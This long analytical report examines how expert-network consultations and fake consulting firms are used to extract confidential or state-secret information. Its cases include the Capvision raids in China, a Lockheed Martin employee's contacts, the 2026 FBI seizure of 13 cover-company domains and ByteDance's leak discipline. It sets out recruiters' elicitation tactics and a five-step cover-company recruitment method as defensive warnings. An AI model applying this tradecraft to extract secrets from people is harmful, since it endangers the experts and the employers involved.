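The payments average about $35,000 each, less than a new client of a Western network often spends on credits in a year, which makes them less suspicious than they sound. The $70 million total is larger than the prospectus suggests, since Capvision earned 95% of its revenue in Greater China in the first nine months of 2021. The police may have counted money from Hong Kong as foreign, while the prospectus counted it as Greater Chinese. The total covers everything these clients bought, and CCTV did not say how much of it paid for secrets.

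### Han's hundred consultations

Han was a senior researcher at a large state-owned company, which CCTV did not name. He held a classified post and his employer did not allow him to take outside work, but he accepted an invitation from Capvision in 2015.

During Han's third consultation, the client asked about a product's cost, profit margin and total profit. Han said he replied that these were trade secrets and that he was unwilling to provide them. Soon after, someone from Capvision phoned him and offered to double his fee if he answered the questions on a form.

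By Han's account, Capvision treated his refusal as a request for more money, although an honest refusal is supposed to end the matter. It also moved the question from the call to a written form, so a compliance officer listening to the call would have heard an expert following the rules.

Han gave more than a hundred consultations over several years. More than 60% were for overseas clients, although he had told Capvision that he would not work for foreigners. He learned by chance who his regular clients were. To earn more, he began downloading classified material from his employer's internal network. A state security officer from Zhuzhou, in Hunan province, said Han downloaded nearly 5,000 files.

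Secrecy officials found that Han had stolen three state secrets, 13 pieces of "intelligence" and 18 commercial secrets and given them to foreign organisations. A court sentenced him to six years in prison.

Chinese law, as quoted by CISTEC (2025), a Japanese organisation that advises on export controls, sorts state secrets into three grades by the damage a leak would do to the country. A leak would do especially serious damage at the highest grade, serious damage at the middle grade, and damage at the lowest. One of Han's three state secrets was in the middle grade and two were in the lowest. More than half of the 34 items were commercial secrets.

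CCTV did not say how many of those items Han had described aloud and how many he had copied from the files, so his case is poor evidence of how much an expert can give away by talking. But it does suggest that regular fees can give an employee a reason to collect documents he doesn't need for his job.

### Lei and the other calling platform

Lei had done postdoctoral research at a centre that a well-known university ran jointly with a large defence manufacturer. He finished in March 2020 and described the work in an online résumé. Capvision found the résumé and recruited him.

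Capvision normally held consultations on its own telephone platform. Before one call in July 2020, it told Lei that the client wanted to use a different conferencing service and that no Capvision employees would take part. The client then asked how many aircraft of a certain military model were in stock. Lei answered, which CCTV attributed to recklessness and a wish to show off.

Officials found that he had disclosed three middle-grade secrets and three of the lowest grade. CCTV reported that he was charged with illegally providing sensitive military information to foreigners, but did not report a verdict.

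Gilman and Martoma also had their most damaging conversation away from the expert network, but they arranged it themselves. In Lei's case, the network relayed the client's request and agreed to stay out of the conversation. That would have removed any protection its platform offered, though this may have been slight. Lau reports in *Capvision raids compound concern in China over consulting clampdown* that Capvision's prospectus described a business that paid experts without knowing the content of their calls.

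A waiting period might have prevented the call, because Lei had left the defence manufacturer only about four months earlier. Capvision would have known this from the résumé that attracted it.

### Mintz, Bain and a wider espionage law

Capvision was the third consultancy police visited that spring. In March 2023 officers raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, a New York firm that investigates companies for its clients, and detained five Chinese employees. In April police questioned staff at Bain's Shanghai office. The government later fined Mintz about $1.5 million for doing statistical work without approval, according to *Capvision says it has addressed China’s concerns about national security* (Liu and Chang, 2023).

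China's legislature adopted a revised Anti-Espionage Law on 26 April, and it took effect on 1 July. Under Article 4 of the revised law, spying includes obtaining or illegally providing state secrets, intelligence, and "other" documents, data, materials or items related to national security and interests. The article covers such acts by foreign organisations and individuals even if they have no connection to a spy agency, so it could apply to a hedge fund or a car manufacturer.

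The new wording can't have been the basis for Han's conviction, because he had already been sentenced when the programme aired. It matters more for later calls, because an expert now has to judge whether an unclassified fact might relate to the national interest. Paul Caulfield, chief legal officer of the rival network Third Bridge, complained that companies cannot measure a risk that nobody has defined (Caulfield, in *Geopolitical risk management*).

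### Capvision's apology and the foreign objections

Capvision didn't contest the accusations. On the night of the broadcast it wrote on WeChat that "national interests come first". Two days later it admitted to "major hidden dangers and loopholes, which have caused serious harm to national security", according to Reuters' *Capvision moves to address China's national security concerns* (2023). It set up a three-person compliance committee under its chief executive, Xu Rujie. CICC Capital, part of the investment bank that once advised the company on a stock-market listing, stopped using Capvision's services.

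The admission adds little to the evidence. China's security police were investigating Capvision, which earned nearly all its money there, and fighting the charges in public could have destroyed the business. Its statement was also general and confirmed neither Han's story nor Lei's.

Foreign business groups said the raids left them unsure what they could still ask. Eric Zheng, president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, called on the authorities to "more clearly delineate" which kinds of due diligence they allowed, according to Asia Financial's *China Raids Capvision Amid Crackdown on Due Diligence Firms*. The EU's Chamber of Commerce said the raids sent "a worrying signal". China's foreign ministry described the raids as normal law enforcement that would help the consulting industry develop healthily. In *Anti-spy actions send warning to anti-China forces, not legitimate foreign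 businesses*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, Wang (2023) accused the critics of ignoring the facts of the case.

Many outsiders suspected that Beijing also wanted to restrict ordinary research. Ma Ju, a commentator interviewed in Radio Free Asia's *China targets foreign-linked consultancy firm for ‘endangering national security’* (2023), argued that consultancies had become targets because they supplied fairly reliable economic data, which the party wanted to control. Other events that spring fit his explanation. Wind, a Chinese provider of financial data, stopped giving overseas clients detailed information on domestic companies. According to Asia Financial, the Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank studies of sensitive Chinese practices had helped trigger the campaign.

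A case that Chinese media publicised in April 2023 also supports the suspicion. A Shenzhen consultant named Li audited supply chains for foreign companies, and a foreign non-governmental organisation hired his firm to check factories for forced labour connected with Xinjiang. According to the official account, Li's firm found none, but the client kept asking for more detailed checks and Li kept agreeing. The authorities presented this as a threat to national security, whereas a Western importer would call it a routine supplier check.

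Even if the government had political reasons for the crackdown, it could still be right about some of the leaks. Zhang Shengqi, another commentator in the same Radio Free Asia report, said that secrets did leak from sensitive parts of the Chinese economy, often through retired employees of companies with military links. It is also hard to see why due diligence on a supplier would require asking about the stock of a military aircraft.

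### How far to trust the broadcast

The Chinese state made the accusations and also owns CCTV, which broadcast them. The programme showed no court documents, contracts or recordings of calls, and espionage trials in China are usually closed to the public. Han and Lei spoke on camera, and no lawyer for Capvision questioned them. One had been sentenced to prison and the other faced prosecution, so both had good reason to blame the company that had paid them.

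The security ministry also uses such cases to teach the public. Purbrick (2025) describes in *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* how the ministry's later social-media campaigns encourage suspicion of foreigners and show model citizens reporting spies. Han's story suits that purpose well, since a man with a secret job gives in to money and ends up in prison. State media had vouched for Capvision's compliance seven years earlier. The company's controls may have since worsened, or the earlier praise may have been as poorly checked as the later criticism.

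Still, the allegations describe specific actions, and some of them have support elsewhere. A global investor told the Taipei Times about a former Chinese official who hinted at unannounced policy with phrases such as "if I were investing my own money". The investor bought depressed securities on this advice, and the trade became one of the firm's best that year. This may not have involved Capvision, but CCTV described the same trick of answering through hypothetical examples.

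The Primary Global Research convictions make the rest more plausible, since those convicted included the network's own staff. The question Han refused to answer, about a product's cost and margin, is also believable because it is an ordinary thing for investors to want to know. A propagandist inventing the scene could have chosen a more dramatic question.

It seems likely that Capvision's staff sometimes pushed experts to say more than they should, and that the lawyers often didn't check. It is much less certain that Han's and Lei's cases happened exactly as CCTV described them. The two cases also don't show how common such calls were. Capvision arranged about 150,000 consultations a year in 2021 and 2022, according to Expert Networks Hub's *Capvision*, a profile that draws partly on the company's listing documents. Han's hundred calls over several years would be a tiny fraction of that business,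 even if all of them were improper.

### What would worry a Western company

Much of the conduct CCTV described would be a problem in any country, but some of it was a serious crime only because of how China defines its secrets.

| Allegation | How it would look in the West | How much depends on Chinese secrecy law |
|---|---|---|
| Offering double the fee after a refusal | An improper way to get a trade secret under US law | Little |
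| Hiding the client's identity | A common practice at Western networks, though US security agencies warn about hidden clients | Little for the practice itself, more for the penalty |
| Skipping legal review | A serious compliance failure | Little |
| Using false names and other people's bank accounts | A sign that somebody is hiding the payment from an employer or the authorities | Little |
| Revealing the stock of a military aircraft | Probably a national-security offence | Little |
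| Revealing a state-owned company's costs and profits | A trade secret, or material non-public information if the company has listed shares | A good deal, since officials may also treat it as intelligence or a state secret |
| Giving foreigners economic data or views on policy | Usually lawful research | Almost entirely |

A case about rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, shows how broadly China can treat commercial facts as state secrets. According to CISTEC's translation of an official account, an industry employee named Cheng sold a man named Ye details of the country's rare-earth purchases and stockpiles, including types, quantities and prices. Officials classed seven items as middle-grade secrets. In November 2023, a court in Nanchang sentenced Ye to 11 years in prison and Cheng to 11 and a half years. Cheng's sentence was partly for taking bribes.

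A supplier might reveal the quantities and prices in an AI company's chip orders. In the United States, the company would normally have to sue over the disclosure. In China, if officials thought such figures mattered to national security, the person who disclosed them might go to prison for much longer than someone convicted of stealing trade secrets in the United States.

Neither Han nor Lei worked in AI, as far as CCTV revealed, and the programme mentioned advanced technology only in general terms. However, Third Bridge's lawyers took the risk to AI calls seriously. In late 2023, Caulfield's *China 2023* advised companies to treat several kinds of Chinese information as largely off limits, including non-public production techniques and data on scientific achievements in fields such as AI, particularly if they affected national security or economic competitiveness. This was a cautious lawyer's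 reading of an unclear law, and no court had ruled that a conversation about training a language model was espionage. AI developers also have commercial reasons to be strict, and ByteDance has disciplined staff over outside consultations.

### Expert calls in China since the raids

The case immediately frightened people away from calls, including many who knew no state secrets. A senior analyst at an American bank, who had used Capvision every week, told the Taipei Times that many experts had cancelled. One Asian hedge fund banned its employees from consulting experts on defence or chipmaking. Another fund stopped using expert networks in China.

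GLG had moved into larger Shanghai offices and was hiring in March 2023. A few months later it was laying off staff in China, according to a Financial Times report reproduced in Today in the Markets' *GLG scales back in China as Beijing zeroes in on due diligence*. A person close to GLG said the cuts matched a worldwide reduction of about 3.5%, so the raids may not have caused them. GLG had less to lose than Capvision, since Greater China accounted for only 6.8% of GLG's revenue in the first half of 2021. GLG also stepped up its compliance checks.

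Third Bridge kept nearly 300 employees in Beijing and Shanghai and changed its rules instead. It refused to let experts in China discuss the country's military, aerospace, surveillance or diplomatic strategy. It continued to arrange calls about semiconductors and AI, but clients had to submit detailed questions or topics in advance for managers' approval. It turned away government employees until 12 months after they had left their posts.

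Third Bridge also began asking clients who would ultimately receive the information. If a consultancy couldn't name its customer, Third Bridge wanted at least a description of the customer's business, location and purpose. It did not promise to share what it learned with the expert. It would refuse China-related work for foreign government agencies, political think tanks and private intelligence firms. These measures address several of CCTV's complaints about Capvision, but they depend on clients describing their customers truthfully.

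Capvision survived, and in October 2023 it announced that regulators considered its "rectification" complete, according to Reuters' *Chinese government says consulting firm Capvision's 'rectification' complete* (2023). It said it had built a more systematic compliance system, but published no figures that would let outsiders judge it. Foreign investors remained wary. David Zweig, an emeritus professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told Chen in *As China’s Capvision probe ends, foreign investors remain skittish* that Beijing's messages were sometimes inconsistent.

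Capvision never completed its Hong Kong listing, but in 2024 it formed a partnership with CEPRES, a firm that analyses private investments. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Capvision News & Updates* also lists a staff party in New York to welcome 2025 and a webinar on tariffs. An industry index from February 2026 still placed the company among the leading networks. Expert Networks Hub cautions that most public figures on Capvision's size date from before the raids, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of its foreign business came back.

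China freed five Mintz employees in March 2025, as the government prepared for Xi Jinping to meet the heads of large foreign companies, according to Fortune's *China frees Mintz employees as it woos top global companies* (2025). Kuhn (2025) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the firm had by then closed its operations in Beijing and Hong Kong.

Chinese firms still sell expert interviews openly. In July 2026 the financial site CNFOL ran a promotional article recommending them to investment funds, listed companies and government researchers. It divided the market into global foreign-owned networks, local firms that serve investors, and think tanks that work for government and business. The authorities have evidently not banned expert interviews, though an advertisement can't show how many foreigners still buy them.

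Chinese authorities continue to warn people about the use of paid consulting to obtain secrets. In June 2026 Xinhua, the state news agency, republished a security ministry account of a researcher named Zhang, who had worked on a classified project during his doctorate and then moved to a university abroad. A man who claimed to manage projects at an investment consultancy gave him meals, gifts and trips, then hired him as a paid adviser. The first questions were academic. Once the man learned that Zhang would be joining a defence organisation in China, he introduced a colleague, and the two began asking about Zhang's earlier research. Zhang told them some of what he knew.

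After Zhang returned home, the two men asked him about a key component of a weapon or other equipment. He changed the subject, later broke off contact and reported the relationship to his employer. The ministry said both men worked for a foreign intelligence service. It decided not to prosecute Zhang because he had come forward, had not known who they were and had caused no serious harm. Unlike Capvision, the consultancy in this story was only a disguise, so better compliance at a real expert network would not have protected Zhang.

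## What security agencies and a defence contractor have reported

Western security agencies describe cases very similar to China's account of Zhang, but with recruiters who work for Beijing. They warn of two risks. In the first, a foreign government becomes a client of a real expert network, which finds experts for it in the usual way without telling them who the client is. In the second, the government sets up a cover company that poses as a consultancy, recruiter or think tank to hide who is collecting the information.

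An expert can often expose a cover company by checking whether its staff and address are real. These checks won't reveal a client hidden behind a genuine expert network. The agencies have published a good deal about cover companies but very little about hidden clients, even though an ordinary expert call is much closer to the hidden-client case.

### Hidden clients of real networks

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees security at companies that do classified work for the government. In 2024 it published a pamphlet about offers of paid consulting. One of the pamphlet's concerns is anonymous clients, since an expert who doesn't know who the client is can't rule out a foreign government. The pamphlet lists warning signs and gives an example about a wind tunnel, which engineers use to test the shape of aircraft and missiles. It also acknowledges that most solicitations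 are legitimate.

Pyzynski, a counterintelligence analyst in the missiles division of the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin, raises the same concern about anonymity in a presentation titled *Expert Networks*, dated 23 April 2025. He describes expert networks as legitimate corporations, but argues that client anonymity gives industrial spies and foreign intelligence services "plausible deniability". If an employer discovers what a caller asked, the network can reply that it was serving a customer, and the customer never has to come forward. Chinese state television made much the same complaint about Capvision's hidden clients.

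A real network would also save an intelligence service the work of finding and screening experts. The service would still need a company to sign the contract, and some networks now ask who will ultimately receive the information, as Third Bridge does for calls about China. But the service could hire an ordinary consultancy to buy the calls, and the consultants might not know who was behind the project either.

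Pyzynski lists disarming language, rephrased questions and abrupt changes of subject among the tactics that Lockheed Martin has observed. All three can be used for elicitation. An expert who declines to give a price may confirm a range when the caller returns to the subject later. But good interviewers use these tactics too, so a recording of the call might not show what the caller was trying to learn.

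His warning signs have a similar weakness. He tells employees that a request is often suspicious if the client is anonymous, or if it is unsolicited and offers a one-on-one consultation tailored to their experience. Nearly every invitation from an expert network fits the second description. If all hostile invitations and 90% of ordinary ones fit it, noticing this sign would raise the odds that an invitation was hostile by only about 11%. The advice makes sense for a missile engineer, who loses little by refusing every call, but it doesn't help a former AI researcher decide which calls to refuse.

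### An email to a finance manager

Pyzynski's main example is a 31-year-old manager who had worked at Lockheed Martin since 2014 and held a Secret clearance. He worked in finance, managed five people and had never had access to the most tightly restricted programmes. His LinkedIn page was easy to find and described his work in detail.

On 23 February 2023 a representative of an expert network based outside the United States emailed the manager, saying that a client was studying makers of military aircraft and wanted to understand how they negotiate and renegotiate proposals. The work would be a one-hour Zoom voice call with no preparation, and the manager could name his fee. He replied that he generally charged $100 an hour, half the usual minimum for an expert, and asked whether the work would be regular.

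The representative obtained his payment details and sent him a screening survey. It asked whether he had negotiated over military jets, whether he had five years' experience in procurement or pricing, and whether he had taken part as a buyer in renegotiations involving BAE Systems or Collins Aerospace, two other defence companies. It also asked for a one-line comment on what a revised proposal must contain. The network was therefore collecting a little of what the client wanted to know before deciding whether he was suitable.

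On the call he learned that the client was in Asia. The caller asked what it cost to source, manufacture and deliver an F-16 to the US government. Pyzynski's slides don't record an answer.

Lockheed Martin's counterintelligence staff intervened within 48 hours of the contact, after an internal alert. The manager told them the F-16 question had seemed strange but not suspicious. He hadn't planned to report the contact, because he didn't know the rules required it, and he meant to continue unless told to stop. Yet company records showed he had completed the yearly security refresher and the training on arms-export rules. Expert networks also rely on yearly training to teach people what they mustn't say.

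He then agreed to report any further contact, and four more approaches followed over the next six weeks.

| Date in 2023 | Who got in touch | What they wanted to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | An American, offering direct contact with a client in Asia | The skills needed for quality-control jobs in the defence industry |
| 14 March | A Pakistani national, on WhatsApp, for a client in Asia | The backgrounds and pay of a company's cost analysts |
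| 16 March | Another Pakistani national, by personal email with a survey | How to evaluate and choose transformers, resistors and capacitors |
| 7 April | A South Korean national, for a market-research firm | Cutting the cost of building fighter jets, and managing suppliers |

The FBI interviewed the manager, who received an adverse entry on his record and later resigned. The investigation had also found that he failed to report two relationships with foreigners, his trips to see them and a deduction from his wages to pay a debt, so the paid consulting may not have been the main reason he left.

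Nobody has established publicly whether an intelligence service was involved. Pyzynski's slide on the outcome lists "Intelligence interest?" without an answer. The LinkedIn profiles of the network's representatives were fakes with stock photographs, and Lockheed Martin couldn't confirm that the people who made contact worked for the firm they named. The expert network may therefore have been a cover company itself, in which case this isn't an example of a hidden client.

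Much of this could also be explained without espionage. Several Asian governments fly the F-16, and anyone negotiating with Lockheed Martin over aircraft or parts would like to know its costs. A manufacturer elsewhere might want to compare its own costs and salaries with Lockheed Martin's. The later approaches could have come from a network that had just added a willing defence expert to its database and was matching him to every new request. Even if the callers were not spying, they may have done something wrong, since a commercial client could still have been seeking trade secrets.

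The case is better evidence of how an employee might respond. A man with a clearance and regular training agreed to a call on the strength of one email, and did not see a request for his employer's costs as a reason to stop. Lockheed Martin knows about the four later approaches because he had promised to report them. Without the first alert, the company would probably not have heard about any of the five. He had no engineering secrets to give. Someone in a similar job at an AI company might know what the company pays for chips or data-centre space.

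### How a cover company recruits

In April 2025 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), which coordinates the government's defences against foreign spies, warned current and former officials about fake consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks. According to a later Shepparton News article, Reuters had reported a month earlier that a network of fake consulting firms was trying to recruit federal employees whom the Trump administration had just dismissed.

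NCSC's *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* lists flattery, urgency, unusually high pay for the role and quick hiring among the red flags. A recruiter may first ask for a report on a harmless subject and later demand one containing non-public information. The NCSC also advised employers to make sure staff know which information is sensitive and to "not leave gray areas". This advice is harder to follow for an AI company than for a government department, which can stamp a document "secret", because a researcher can share general skill and the result of an unpublished experiment in the same sentence.

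On 3 June 2026, the security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly warned about Chinese intelligence officers posing as recruiters and consultants. According to MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026), the officers pretend to work for "cover companies" that claim to be outside China.

Five Eyes' *Safeguarding Our Secrets* sets out the method in five steps:

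1. The recruiter advertises a job on a site such as LinkedIn, Indeed or Upwork, then ranks the applicants by how likely they are to have access to sensitive information.
2. In an online interview, the recruiter may start asking about the applicant's government contacts or military unit.
3. The applicant writes a trial report, for example on trade or on China's relations with another country.
4. The recruiter says the client needs more privileged information for further reports, and usually moves the conversation to an encrypted app.
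5. The recruit receives anything from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, often from the account of someone they have never met.

Recruiters used to approach targets directly more often, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. Advertising jobs brings the targets to them and makes the first conversation seem more natural, because applicants expect questions about previous jobs and have a reason to impress the person asking.

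The cover companies in these warnings mostly want written reports rather than calls. A recruit who writes several reports has more time and more chances to notice what is happening, and investigators may later find the reports. An expert on a one-hour call has only a few seconds to judge each question, and investigators may find little evidence if nobody records the call.

But both depend on combining separate pieces of information. The agencies pointed out that applicants often have no classified information, but that unclassified facts can become part of a larger picture when combined with more sensitive reporting. In guidance quoted by The Record, a branch of MI5 described a person's knowledge and contacts as "pieces of the jigsaw". The agencies had government policy and military bases in mind, but the reasoning applies equally well to a supplier's remark about when an AI company's servers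 will arrive.

New Zealand had issued its own warning in 2024. In the case study reproduced in NZSIS's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*, the country's security service describes fake consultancy jobs that begin with an article on a harmless subject and gradually move to sensitive questions. People have often shared more than they should by the time they realise the employer is fake.

German officials warned in 2017 that Chinese operatives were posing as recruiters and consultants on LinkedIn to reach thousands of German officials and politicians, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank that favours a tough policy towards China. FDD also quotes the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, who said in 2023 that suspected Chinese operatives had approached up to 20,000 Britons online. Many of those approached may have ignored the message.

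### The seizure of 13 websites

On 10 June 2026, a week after the joint bulletin, the FBI seized 13 internet domains. The Justice Department said that suspected Chinese agents had used them since November 2023 to run fake consulting companies, including Centrik Global Consulting and Pulse Wave Global. The companies advertised on several job sites for a "Senior Analyst" or an "International Affairs Consultant" to advise unnamed clients, and offered relatively large payments for research reports.

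The operators used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, and had recruits sign contracts and confidentiality agreements to make the companies look genuine. Real networks also use confidentiality agreements, so being asked to sign one is normally reassuring. The agreements may also have discouraged recruits from asking a colleague or a security officer for advice. Once someone had started work, the operators pressed for "insider" information.

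Some of the disguises were poor. The supposed staff of one company had the same names as characters in the 2004 comedy *Anchorman*, according to FDD's *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026). The operators paid through PayPal from overseas accounts and foreign bank cards. The Justice Department says they also used cryptocurrency to hide where the money came from.

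The operators deny that any foreign government was involved. Shepparton News reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegation of a Chinese espionage threat "entirely fabricated" and "malicious slander". China's foreign ministry used the same words about the Five Eyes bulletin. It told The Record that the five countries run the world's largest intelligence network and that their spying is the real threat.

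Neither denial explains who was paying for the reports. The public case against the Chinese government is also less complete than someone reading only the headlines would think. The FBI presented its evidence in an affidavit for seizure warrants, which require much less proof than a criminal conviction. The alleged crimes were bribery of current and former officials, identity theft and money laundering, not espionage. The false names and hidden payments are strong evidence of deception. The link to Beijing depends more on the FBI's assessment and on the subjects of the reports. Those subjects interested the Chinese government but would interest other buyers too.

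Two earlier cases are firmer proof that Chinese intelligence has used consulting as cover. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, first accepted foreign-policy consulting work through social media. He received 20 years in prison in 2019 for conspiring to pass US defence secrets to China. Dickson Yeo, a former doctoral student in Singapore, used consulting and networking sites to find and recruit Americans for Chinese intelligence. He pleaded guilty in a US court in 2020.

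The seizures don't seem to have stopped the practice. On 30 June Bill Hayton, a China specialist, asked publicly whether a Singapore-based advisory firm that was approaching Western analysts was a front for Chinese intelligence. *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026), from the think tank FDD, reports that two other sites shared almost identical technical details with the firm's site, and that a fourth shared some of them. The fourth gave the registration number of an unrelated London charity, listed phone numbers that regulators reserve for films and advertised publications dated months in the future.

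FDD says the evidence doesn't concretely tie the four sites to Chinese intelligence. All four were built with Lovable, an AI tool for making websites, which suggests that setting up a new cover company may now take little effort. In November a CNN investigation found more than 100 other suspicious sites, according to International Business Times' *FBI Shut Down 13 Suspected Chinese Spy Websites* (2026). Nobody has said publicly how many people these sites recruited or what those people revealed, so the number of sites doesn't show whether the effort succeeded.

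### Collectors who pose as investors

An investor has good reasons to ask a young company how its technology works and how long its money will last. The founder has a strong reason to answer, because an investment is worth far more than an expert's hourly fee. Someone posing as an investor could question the founder directly. They could also question former employees and customers through an expert network without attracting attention, since investors routinely do this.

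Ynetnews' *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows* summarises an investigation by The Times of London, which interviewed five American intelligence experts. The experts said China and Russia use people posing as investors, researchers and romantic partners to get close to American technology workers. They also said China holds start-up competitions in the United States to collect business plans and technical data. According to Ynetnews, the US government routinely warns start-ups about pitch competitions that Chinese institutions organise.

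The head of a Silicon Valley biotech company described one such competition. He had to wear a microphone while government representatives watched from the back. He won $50,000, which the organisers paid into his personal account rather than the company's. American authorities then froze his federal funding, and he closed the company. He suspected that the company's Asian investors were the reason, but he couldn't be sure.

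These accounts are weaker evidence than the cases of Mallory and Yeo. One of the experts, James Mulvenon, works for a firm that advises companies on the risks of investing in China. He inferred a campaign partly from the large number of sophisticated LinkedIn requests he received from young Chinese women, but strangers send such requests for many reasons, including ordinary fraud. An organiser may also record a pitch simply to judge it later. None of the examples concerns an AI developer.

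### Where AI comes into the warnings

The official warnings about consulting have much more to say about AI as a tool for recruiters than about AI companies as targets.

| Warning | People it is meant to protect | How it mentions AI |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, April 2025 | Current and former US government employees | Not at all |
| Five Eyes, June 2026 | Government and military staff, and others with indirect access to government information | Not at all |
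| Justice Department, June 2026 | Current and former holders of security clearances | Only as a way to make photographs and other content for fake companies |
| FBI video, 2026 | Companies as well as government | Mainly as a way to create convincing recruiters |

The FBI video comes closest to describing the danger to an AI company. In it, Roman Rozhavsky, who runs the bureau's counterintelligence division, says foreign intelligence officers use online consulting companies to approach Americans. They may first ask for a research paper and later for classified data or a company's proprietary information. He also says foreign actors often seek source code and research data, according to *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. AI companies have plenty of both, but Rozhavsky was describing threats to American industry in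 general, including agriculture.

One warning does name AI as a target, but it comes from a think tank. FDD (2025) reports that Chinese intelligence has tried to recruit academics and valuable people in the private sector, especially in critical technologies such as AI. It adds that many Chinese operations use fake consulting and headhunting companies supposedly based in Singapore or Hong Kong. It doesn't cite a case in which such a company recruited someone from an AI developer.

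The agencies may focus on government because they are responsible for protecting state secrets and can order people with clearances to report foreign contacts. Their focus doesn't necessarily mean that they think AI companies are safe. A researcher at a private AI company may have no duty to report such contacts and may never see the warnings.

### No confirmed case against an AI company

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a foreign state using an expert network to get information from an AI company's staff or suppliers. Steptoe mentions the first US conviction for stealing confidential AI technology to benefit a foreign adversary, evidently Linwei Ding's. But Ding was a Google employee who took the information himself, and a judge has since overturned the espionage part of the verdict.

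Governments often keep such cases secret. *Covert Connections*, an article on the US Air University's website about the use of LinkedIn to recruit defence insiders, withholds "for security reasons" the number of reports that federal agencies are investigating. An agency that discovers a hidden client may prefer to watch it without revealing the case. The AI company also has reason to keep quiet, because an announcement could alarm investors and show rivals which secret was worth stealing.

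Many cases might never reach an agency. An expert who doesn't know who the client is may see nothing to report, and explaining a training method aloud doesn't leave evidence such as missing files or a suspicious trade. The Lockheed Martin manager didn't report his foreign contacts even though he had a security clearance and was legally required to report them.

AI companies may also have been poor at noticing leaks. The Washington Times (2024) reported that investigators from Gladstone AI, which studies AI risks, had found minimal security and careless attitudes among AI professionals. One of them, Edouard Harris, passed on an insider's account of a security official at an AI lab who seemed to know little about Chinese technology theft. That account is third-hand and more than two years old. AI companies have advertised many more insider-threat jobs since then, so they may now be better at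 catching leaks.

The lack of cases may also mean that foreign states seldom use this route because they have better ones. *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials* (DiMolfetta, October 2026) reported that hackers had impersonated an Anthropic employee and former officials to approach AI policy experts. The hackers built up trust and then tried to steal access to the experts' cloud accounts, according to the security company Proofpoint. They did not offer to pay for a consultation. An attacker who gets into an account can read years of documents, which is more than one person would remember and be willing to share on a call.

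The US government has publicised many other cases. It has prosecuted people who met their recruiters through consulting offers and put its own notices on the fake companies' websites. If foreign states were buying expert calls about AI companies on a large scale, one might therefore expect at least one example to have surfaced by now. The lack of one is some evidence against large-scale buying, but its strength depends on how likely each case is to become public. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 5% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that all of them had stayed hidden would be 36% with 20 cases, but below 1% with 100. If each case had only a 1% chance of becoming public, all 100 would stay hidden about 37% of the time.

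## How AI companies restrict staff consulting

In September 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, announced that it had penalised ten employees for taking part in paid interviews with outsiders. ByteDance also makes the Doubao chatbot and the language models it runs on. The announcement is the best public evidence that people at an AI developer accept such calls, but it doesn't show that any of the ten talked about AI.

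### What ByteDance has reported

ByteDance's discipline committee issues a bulletin on misconduct in mainland China about every three months. According to Deep News' *ByteDance Report* (2025), ten employees had broken the company's code of conduct and its information-security rules. The committee warned that consulting firms contact staff through LinkedIn, the Chinese careers network Maimai and the social media app Xiaohongshu, and use "expert interviews" or "industry research" as a pretext for obtaining confidential information. It advised employees to refuse.

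The five bulletins from September 2025 to September 2026 cover 479 dismissals, but press reports on them give a number for paid interviews only once.

| Bulletin | Period covered | Employees dismissed | Referred to judicial authorities | Paid interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | April–June 2025 | 100 | 8 | Ten employees penalised |
| December 2025 | July–September 2025 | 120 | 14 | No mention in press summary |
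| March 2026 | October–December 2025 | 65 | 7 | Involved in some of the year's lawsuits over leaks |
| June 2026 | January–March 2026 | 80 | Not given | Listed as a violation, without a number |
| September 2026 | April–June 2026 | 114 | 8 | No mention in press report |

The December figures come from a short summary by 智通財經 (2025), a Chinese financial news service, so the full bulletin may have covered paid interviews. In March, ByteDance disclosed that it had filed 12 civil lawsuits in 2025 against staff it accused of leaking confidential information. Some of these leaks happened in paid outside consultations, according to Dao Insights' *China’s tech giants are closing ranks on corruption* (2026). A lawsuit takes more effort than a dismissal, so ByteDance probably considered at least some of the leaks serious.

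National Business Daily's *字节跳动通报* (2026) reports that the June bulletin listed taking part in paid interviews and revealing business data among the violations. The September 2025 report is less specific and does not say whether the ten employees had disclosed anything or had only accepted the interviews.

Information security accounted for 45 of the 80 dismissals in the June bulletin, but not all of them involved expert calls. In the main case, a former employee had lent a login for Feishu, ByteDance's workplace software, to an ex-colleague who had joined another company in the industry. The ex-colleague used it to keep downloading confidential material. A rival with this kind of access has little need to pay for expert calls. Ifeng's *字节通报二季度违规案例* (2026) describes similar cases in the September bulletin. Some employees looked up confidential information and passed it to other companies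 in the industry through messaging apps or by showing it to them in person. Another employee used AI tools to produce more than a hundred documents containing confidential information, then saved them to a personal account.

### What the figures leave out

The published accounts don't identify the clients or the firms that arranged the interviews, so it's unclear whether ByteDance's staff were talking to investors through an ordinary expert network, to competitors, or to a cover company. The accounts also don't describe how ByteDance found out, which would help in judging how many interviews it missed. ByteDance has well over 100,000 employees, so ten is fewer than one in 10,000, but that figure includes only people the company caught and reported in one quarter.

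The "business data" may have had nothing to do with AI. ByteDance also sells advertising and runs a large online shopping business, and investors have good reason to ask about both because its shares aren't listed. An employee who revealed how much merchants were spending on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, would fit the description as well as one who revealed how many chips the company had ordered.

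ByteDance's November 2024 misconduct bulletin included an intern who had sabotaged the training of an AI model, TechNode reported. Given that precedent, ByteDance's not mentioning AI in connection with paid interviews is weak evidence that no interview exposed a training method. It is weak because the press had already reported the sabotage, whereas describing a leaked method could reveal more of it.

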